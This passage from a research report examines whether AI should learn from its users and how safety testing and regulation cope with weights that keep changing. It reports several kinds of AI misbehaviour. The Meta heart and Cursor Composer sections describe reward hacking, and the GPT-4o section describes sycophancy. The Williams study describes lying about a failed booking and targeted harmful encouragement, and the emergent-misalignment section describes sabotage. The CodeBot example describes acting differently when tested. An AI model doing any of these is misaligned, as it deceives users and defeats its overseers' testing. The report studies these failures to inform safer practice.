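The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, wrote that the two limits of current AI he found most plausible were continual learning and data efficiency. He thought human-level continual learning could be only a few years away, but he wasn't sure AI needed it to automate research. He suggested that a developer could learn from all its deployed agents, which might make up for the amount of data each lesson takes. Huge stores of files, regular weight updates and quickly built RL environments might make up for the remaining shortfall.

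Kokotajlo's substitutes are a mix of live use and curated data, so his forecast does not show which would supply more of the training signal.

The group has since changed its dates a great deal, for reasons that have little to do with continual learning. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they had expected. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

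In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their main evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters extrapolated from several trends, including AI's research judgement and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do. None of the trends they list measures whether a model's weights keep changing after release.

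AI has sped up research considerably without any publicly known breakthrough in continual learning. Automating a researcher's whole job may be harder, since a good researcher also learns from months of failed experiments. Patel found it very implausible that AI systems without a child's ability to learn would discover a learning method that people have sought for most of a century.

A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replied that the AI systems would only have to speed up ordinary research. If people needed ten more years to find the method, a fivefold speed-up would cut that to two years. At the twofold speed-up METR estimates, it would still take five years.

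The commenter also described how continual learning develops in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. Until early 2027, developers simply update their models more often, going from every few months to every month or week. Later that year, automated research produces a more humanlike method. On most measures, actual progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 per cent. The scenario came out in April 2025, so at three quarters of its pace, a change it predicted for February 2027 would arrive around September 2027. This estimate is rough, because the frequency of updates may not follow the same trend as benchmark scores.

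Automated research could also produce more curated data. The commenter imagines thousands of AI agents learning from customers that they lack a skill, then building RL environments to practise it. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't teach an AI to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies of it to a thousand different wars.

### Investments

Investors have put large sums into companies that want AI to learn from experience. In April 2026, Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver founded, raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, normally a start-up's first major funding. Oak Lab, another new company, has a similar aim.

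Both companies are trying to build agents that learn from their own experience, which doesn't require customers. Like AlphaProof, such agents could practise entirely on curated data. If Ineffable Intelligence succeeds mainly in simulation, developers may need their users' records less than they do now. Malde's start-up, Trajectory, is much closer to learning from deployment, because it uses records from live products.

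Large investments are also weak evidence that the investors expect success. Suppose a $1.1 billion stake would be worth fifty times as much if the company achieved its aim and nothing if it failed. The investors would break even on average with a 2 per cent chance of success. Investors also have reasons to promote the fields they invest in, so essays such as *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026), which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the same month, add little to the evidence.

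The leading developers know more about their own models, so their spending might be a better guide. Patel argued in December 2025 that labs wouldn't pay for environments that teach models to use Excel or make slides if they expected models to learn such skills on the job soon. But he acknowledged the reply that teaching a common skill once costs less than having the model relearn it for every customer. A developer that expected a breakthrough in 2028 would also need to buy environments in 2026, because it has to sell models in the meantime. The $10 billion or more that developers spend on data each year is therefore good evidence of what they need now, but not of what they expect in two years.

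### How much to trust the forecasters

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI, mostly because they underestimated progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Some of the largest misses are below.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
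| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

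Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months. If Douglas's one-year forecast needs the same adjustment, it would come true between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. But the adjustment may not apply, because he is a researcher, not a company leader, and the pattern comes from forecasts of what AI would be able to do.

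Todd's results are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI will stay bad at something for another decade, but they are a much worse guide to how developers will train it. In March 2025 he expected progress to keep coming from pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and better software around agents. All four have continued to work, and none of them requires a model to learn from its users. Someone could have correctly expected rapid progress in 2025 and still been wrong, so far, to conclude that models must soon learn on the job.

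Patel predicted in December 2025 that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, as far as outsiders can tell without continuously updating their main assistants from live use. Continual learning may still be necessary for AI to do whole jobs, as Patel believes, but the companies evidently didn't need it to reach that revenue.

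Faster AI progress could favour either training in simulators or learning from live deployment. It would make simulators cheaper to build, but more capable agents could also take on longer and more valuable work for customers, which would give developers more to learn from.

The forecasting questions that Todd reviews, including some from a panel called LEAP, cover benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, but not where the training signal will come from. A forecasting platform could ask whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI will confirm before 2028 that it updates its main assistant at least weekly on the previous week's conversations. A yes would show that the delay had shrunk, but for Patel's larger claim to hold, those updates would also have to improve the model more than the curated training behind each new release does.

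## Experiments and incidents in which learning from users made models worse

Frequent training on users' reactions can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o five times in about a year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update combined many small changes that the company had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct and safe and whether users like them, and weights each signal to set how much it affects the result.

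The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are made up.) If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

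0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Training favours honesty at w = 0.30 but flattery at w = 0.35, even though the primary signal still makes up almost two thirds of the reward.

The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat had looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test liked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' concerns.

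The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured thumbs-up clicks, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether it has become more useful or just more flattering.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a release over problems like this even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. It still considered users' clicks useful for training, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and did not promise to stop using them.

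OpenAI published no results for the same update without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage the clicks did.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much their training rewarded users' approval (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It measured approval by the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot add to about one reply in a thousand.

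The researchers trained a classifier on a million past replies to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. They used its prediction as a reward, alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version of the model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
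| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on experts' preferences, so the live users may not have noticed the full decline. The smaller gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often add a heart as they leave, so past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models began ending conversations too early, and one answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

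The side effect looks large compared with the gain. At the highest weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies, while replies containing "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000 per million, or about 74 more for every extra heart.

Hearts do reflect satisfaction to some extent, since people who gave more of them on their first day were slightly more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. But Han and colleagues found that training on hearts mainly made the model more cheerful, and the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

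Training on hearts also lowered safety scores in both trained versions. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the classifier sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering out unsafe examples hardly helped.

### Composer's two reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways that Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. This happened even though Cursor rewards Composer partly for what users do with its edits, which should be harder to manipulate than a heart reaction.

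When training its Composer model, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a penalty.

To see why this paid, suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer succeeds with probability p, its expected reward for trying is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

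This is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, much like a reward of 0, so in those cases breaking the call is better than trying. Training can make broken calls more common without rewarding them directly, because each failed attempt makes a proper call less likely on similar tasks. The probabilities must add up to 1, so everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

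In the second hack, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This was harder to correct, because a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward did nothing to limit the questions, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

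Cursor designed Tab's reward to favour making no suggestion over making a doubtful one. That works for suggestions nobody requested, but someone who has asked Composer to change a file usually wants the change.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but they argue that a model is less likely to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working software and will object if they don't get it, so each hack is in effect reported as a bug.

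Composer's hacks support this only in part. Users could see that Composer hadn't done the work, and many were presumably annoyed, but the reward didn't count their annoyance against the model. Live use also provided evidence that Composer was asking too many questions, but Cursor had to track how often the model made edits to discover it.

Users sometimes prefer bad answers, though the argument also assumes that they object to them. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more, although the sycophancy could harm their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with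 the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. After a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary one.

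A developer who trained on those ratings would probably make the model less accurate under pressure. But the study measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and people may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its corrections. Versions told to flatter users also scored no higher than the ordinary model, so extra flattery may stop raising ratings after a certain point.

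Evidence from existing preference data is more reassuring. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets in which people chose between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of that preference was appropriate because the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, where members of the public vote, the margin reached 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral claim. For the same kind of claim, the margin was −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values, meaning that its annotators, who came from five countries, preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

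Users' approval is therefore a decent guide for many requests, but a poor one when someone needs to hear that they are wrong. Feedback on code has a similar weakness. A programmer will complain if a program crashes but may keep an edit with a security flaw for months, and a reward for edits that stay in the codebase would count that edit as a success.

Developers can't avoid sycophancy just by replacing users with an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models whose judges played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause sycophancy, so a typical judge might do less harm.

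An assistant that only keeps notes about its users can also become more sycophantic, even though its weights stay fixed. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback can produce harmful behaviour that only a few users see, which is harder for testers to notice than flattery of every user. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and collected new ratings.

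In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described problems such as drug abuse, and some rewarded the model for encouraging the behavior.

When the researchers set up the experiment so that only 2 per cent of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from what it knew about them. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. Targeting gets more reward than treating everyone alike, because the other 98 per cent would respond badly to the harmful answers.

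Random checks would often miss this. If a tester reads 50 conversations, the chance that none involves a susceptible user is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the models' scores on those tests but did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking at all.

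The users in these experiments were simulated, and nobody knows how many real people would reward such behaviour. The descriptions of susceptible users often said that they were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without that hint. Some people may also deliberately corrupt the feedback by rewarding harmful answers. Williams and colleagues expected separate weights for each user to make these problems worse, because each model would then have to please only one person.

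In more recent simulations, El and Zou (2025) found similar trade-offs when they trained models to compete for an audience's purchases, votes and social media engagement (*Moloch's Bargain*). Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. Vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. Engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent, though a relative increase that large may start from a low base. The models did this even when instructed to stay truthful.

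### Refusals after further training

Models can lose some of their safety training even when nobody rewards harmful behaviour. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests and then trained it on ordinary tasks. The first two columns of results show how often it complied with harmful requests afterwards, and the last two show its accuracy on the new task.

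| New task | Harmful compliance, ordinary training | Harmful compliance, with replay | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Coding | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7% | 18.9% |

The training data was harmless in every case. With replay, the developer mixes in old safety examples and trains the model to respond to them as it did before. Replay needed only 250 of these examples for the mathematics task. But it can make a model too cautious. In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the model with replay refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 per cent for the model without it.

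*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples was enough to raise compliance with harmful requests from almost zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. Inside one model, the signal for refusing was still present, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it in the last layers. This explains why a few safety examples could restore the refusals. Making the model begin its answer with a fixed refusal phrase also halved harmful compliance, without changing the weights.

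Both groups trained their models to imitate examples, as Tencent did and Shopify partly does. Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage to safety, as with other abilities, at least when a program checks the answers. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points on average, while imitation raised it by about 25 points.

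The average makes reinforcement learning look safer than it was, because it includes mathematics models that had little safety training to begin with. The fairest comparison is between models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which itself gave harmful responses to 9.9 per cent of the prompts in the largest test. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 15.7 per cent, while training by imitation raised it to 27.5 per cent in one model and 50.3 per cent in another.

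Cho and colleagues also derived a condition under which reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged. Suppose the original model gives a response of type r with probability p₀(r), and such responses earn the reward with probability g(r). The ideal trained model gives them with probability

p(r) = p₀(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward has nothing to do with whether a response is safe, the share of safe responses stays the same. A reward for correct mathematics nearly meets this condition.

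Users' approval does not, because people tend to dislike refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time, and that users approve of 20 per cent of refusals and 80 per cent of the answers that comply. If β is 0.2, the trained model refuses with probability

0.9e¹ / (0.9e¹ + 0.1e⁴) ≈ 0.31

The numbers are invented, but Meta's heart classifier had the same bias against refusals. A developer that learns from users therefore needs a separate safety reward, as Meta had, with enough weight to offset that bias.

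### Broader misalignment after reward hacking

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also start to behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In late 2025, Anthropic reported this in models that had learned reward hacking in its own RL environments for coding. The models' misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*).

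Other researchers have found weaker or less consistent effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. The model showed no misalignment on the main test, but internal activity that the researchers associated with a toxic persona increased.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They built coding tasks with known loopholes. When the prompt described and prohibited the loopholes, all four models learned to use them anyway. Some then behaved worse on unrelated tests, but the largest model, with 120 billion weights, hardly changed.

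The results also varied a lot between runs. Two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, then went through the same training with different random seeds. In a test that gives the model a chance to frame a colleague for misconduct, one copy did so 65 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

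The researchers also tried to give the model this view in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. Its answers then favoured reward hacking, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinions were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it.

These experiments used obvious cheats, such as ending a program before its tests could run, and none trained a model on real users' reactions. Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions were milder, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether either hack affected its behaviour elsewhere. However, Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned from simulated users often carried over to other settings.

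Telling the model that cheating is acceptable would also be awkward in live training. In a simulation, the instruction affects only practice tasks, but in a live product the model trains on work it does for customers. If Cursor put such an instruction in Composer's prompt, customers would be using a model that had been told it could cheat. Cursor could instead add the instruction afterwards, when it calculates the update, but the data would no longer be fully on-policy because Composer would have produced the sessions without the instruction.

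## Safety tests and regulation when the weights keep changing

A model that learns from its users can learn harmful behavior after testing ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that test results would therefore expire if models kept learning during deployment.

### How a test result expires

Suppose a government's AI safety institute tests a model and reports on its abilities and risks before the developer releases it. If the weights keep changing after release, the report will describe a model that nobody is using any more. Repeating the tests can be slow. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, experts make increasingly sophisticated requests and measure how much dangerous information it gives them.

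The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, it learns from security researchers who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons. Nobody intends it to get better at exploiting the flaws, but it does, so the original test results no longer reflect its abilities.

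CodeBot's refusals also weaken. Some users object that they are security professionals who need the code to test a system's defences, and many of them are telling the truth. When training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns over thousands of conversations that people who object are usually legitimate, so it complies more readily. Lying users are just as pleased to get the code as honest ones, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

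CodeBot may also learn to recognise a test by its formal wording or systematic questions, and behave more cautiously then than with ordinary users. Testing it more often could make this worse if testers use the live product, because CodeBot learns from their questions too and may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

Weaker refusals are the most likely of these scenarios, since experiments have found that even harmless further training can undo safety training. Clicks carry little information, so they are unlikely to greatly improve a model's dangerous skills, though it could learn much more from experts' long sessions through self-distillation. Keeping test questions out of the training data is fairly easy, because a developer can copy the weights at any time and test the copy with its learning switched off. The model may still recognise tests for other reasons, but a model with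 fixed weights may do so too.

The Initiative describes a test result as having a half-life, which a simple formula can illustrate. If each update has a probability q of overturning a result, the chance that the result still holds after n updates is

(1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 0.1 per cent, this falls to a half after 693 updates, or 144 days for a model that changes every five hours. At q = 1 per cent, it takes 69 updates, or two weeks. These values of q are invented, but a developer could estimate the real one by running the same tests on many successive checkpoints.

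### What testing every checkpoint achieves

Cursor's practice with Composer suggests a reply to the Oxford argument. Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it, so users still get a fixed, tested model, however often Cursor releases a new one.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the tests are thorough. They have to be quick to fit into a five-hour cycle. If an expert study of biological risks took two weeks, a developer on this schedule would release 67 checkpoints in that time. It could run quick tests on every release and the full study on every 67th, but it would have to assume that nothing important had changed between full studies.

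Quick tests are also bad at catching slow change. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor runs its tests because an update may be worse than the previous version in unexpected ways. Suppose that a model complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests, and that each update adds 0.01 of a percentage point. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting one such step would take

n ≈ 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0001² ≈ 16 million

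test prompts for each version. After 100 updates, or three weeks, the rate has doubled to 2 per cent, and detecting the change from the original takes only about 2,400 prompts per version. A developer should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed, thoroughly tested version as well as with the last one.

Live use also reveals failures that laboratory tests miss, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. But it best reveals failures that annoy users or show up in a developer's monitoring. Someone who wanted help with a weapon and got it won't complain, so live use can't replace tests for dangerous abilities.

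### Where the argument starts to bite

The Oxford argument applies to the five forms of learning to very different degrees.

| Form of learning | What a test result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context or external memory | The weights that everyone uses | Users' notes may change the model's behaviour |
| Logs used for the next model | The released model, until its successor arrives | The same as in testing today |
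| Frequent tested checkpoints | One checkpoint, perhaps for a few hours | Little time for slow tests; gradual change |
| Separate weights for each customer | One customer's version | Too many versions to test fully |
| Continuous updates | A copy saved at an earlier time | Users get changes before anyone tests them |

Safety testing becomes harder once new checkpoints arrive faster than the slowest important test can finish. A developer that releases a checkpoint every month can complete a two-week study of each one before the next arrives, but a developer that releases one every five hours can't, even if it runs some tests on every release.

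Separate weights for each customer would also multiply the number of versions to test. If 10,000 companies each had a version that changed weekly, the developer would have 520,000 versions to test in a year. Outside researchers couldn't help with this testing, because they would have no access to the companies' private models. The developer would have to test a sample and rely on limits built into the update process.

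A developer that updates a model continuously can still test saved copies, perhaps every hour. But the developer then finds a fault only after users have been exposed to it, whereas a test before release can prevent the exposure. Finding faults late may be acceptable for code suggestions, which a programmer can ignore, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could help with a cyberattack.

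### European rules

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale and a new one after any "substantial modification". As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, a change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A system can therefore learn from its users without a new assessment, as long as it stays within the limits the provider set at the start.

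CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change its accuracy for different demographic groups. If the original assessment covered this retraining and set limits on such changes, the retailer could probably continue without a new assessment. It would probably need a new one if it also began using the system to judge current employees for promotion and added analysis of video recordings.

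A planned update to one AI system can still cause problems in others that rely on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery, a second that uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetics, and a third that uses it to set alarms for patients on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. But its scores now mean something slightly different. The alarms may therefore work less well even though nobody has changed the alarm system, and testing each system separately would miss the problem.

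General assistants fit these rules badly. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare a new version with. According to Arthur Cox, the rules for employment and several other areas start on 2 December 2027, later than planned. As of June 2026, the Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification.

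Different rules apply to the underlying models. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run and include everything its provider does to it afterwards. A developer that released 1,750 checkpoints of its own model in a year would legally still have one model. But providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, so the developer couldn't treat an old risk assessment as final.

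Companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to run lighter tests at points they may define by time, computing power or stage of development. They must also update their risk report when a model's abilities or tendencies change materially, for instance through further post-training. If a deliberate change triggers the update, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change, though they can reuse earlier work that still applies.

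That rule would probably stop a developer from releasing a much more dangerous checkpoint after only five hours of work. It is less clear how the rule applies to slow drift, when no single update makes a material difference. It is also unclear whether a change the model learns from its users is "deliberate", since the developer chose to let the model learn but not what it learned. The code partly guards against drift by generally requiring providers to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if, for example, the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, but they would need to test for drift to know that.

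### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They decide for themselves when a modification is substantial, but must explain how in their safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

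A developer could judge each of 1,750 small updates to be insubstantial and publish no new report all year, even if the model changed a great deal in that time. It could instead promise to compare each release with the last version it reported on, and to publish a new report once the difference passed a stated limit. New York could enforce such a promise, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time the developer fails to follow its own framework and up to $3 million each time after that.

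Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so a model could cross the threshold by learning from its users after release. New York excludes companies that only build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cursor did more than build an application when it trained Composer from Kimi K2.5, so coverage would depend on the amount of computing power used. Neither law would cover a model below the threshold, however often it updated itself.

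Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The definition covers only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A gradual weakening of a model's refusals wouldn't count by itself.

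New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or has good reason to believe so. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours and takes 30 days to reach that point would already have released 144 more checkpoints, and could release another 14 before the deadline. The checkpoint that caused the harm might then be 158 versions old, and the developer could investigate it only if it had kept a copy.

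From 2028, Illinois will also require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table compares these periods with a release every five hours, or 4.8 releases a day.

| Requirement | Period | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| New York: incident report | 72 hours | 14 |
| California: incident report | 15 days | 72 |
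| California and New York: summary of risks from internal use | 3 months, unless agreed otherwise | About 440 |
| EU code: updated report on the most capable models | 6 months | About 880 |
| Illinois: independent audit | 1 year | About 1,750 |

The last figure sounds worse than it is, because the audit isn't a test of the model. In Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor's job is to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and to assess its internal controls. An auditor can do this for a fast process by taking a sample. If a developer had skipped its own tests for 3 per cent of its releases, a random sample of 100 releases would include at least one of these with probability

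1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Developers must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The audit could therefore show that a developer ran its tests 1,750 times, but it might not show whether the tests were good.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulators have a more developed way to deal with repeated updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for each change it covers.

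For example, a company that makes software for finding tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. The company could then release many versions, but would need a new application to make the software diagnose a different disease.

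The same approach would suit Composer in some ways. A regulator could approve Cursor's update process, including its tests and the results that would block a release. But a tumour detector does one job, and doctors can establish the right answers, whereas a general assistant does thousands of jobs, many with no agreed answer. Nobody could list all the ways such a model might change. Composer asked unnecessary questions because of an unforeseen fault in its reward, which a plan written beforehand would probably have missed too.

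A plan could still set limits on the most serious risks. It might require a developer to stop releasing updates if the model became more willing to help with malware, but let the developer change how the model formats code. This would be much narrower than certifying that every version was safe, but a regulator could check it.

### Limits on drift

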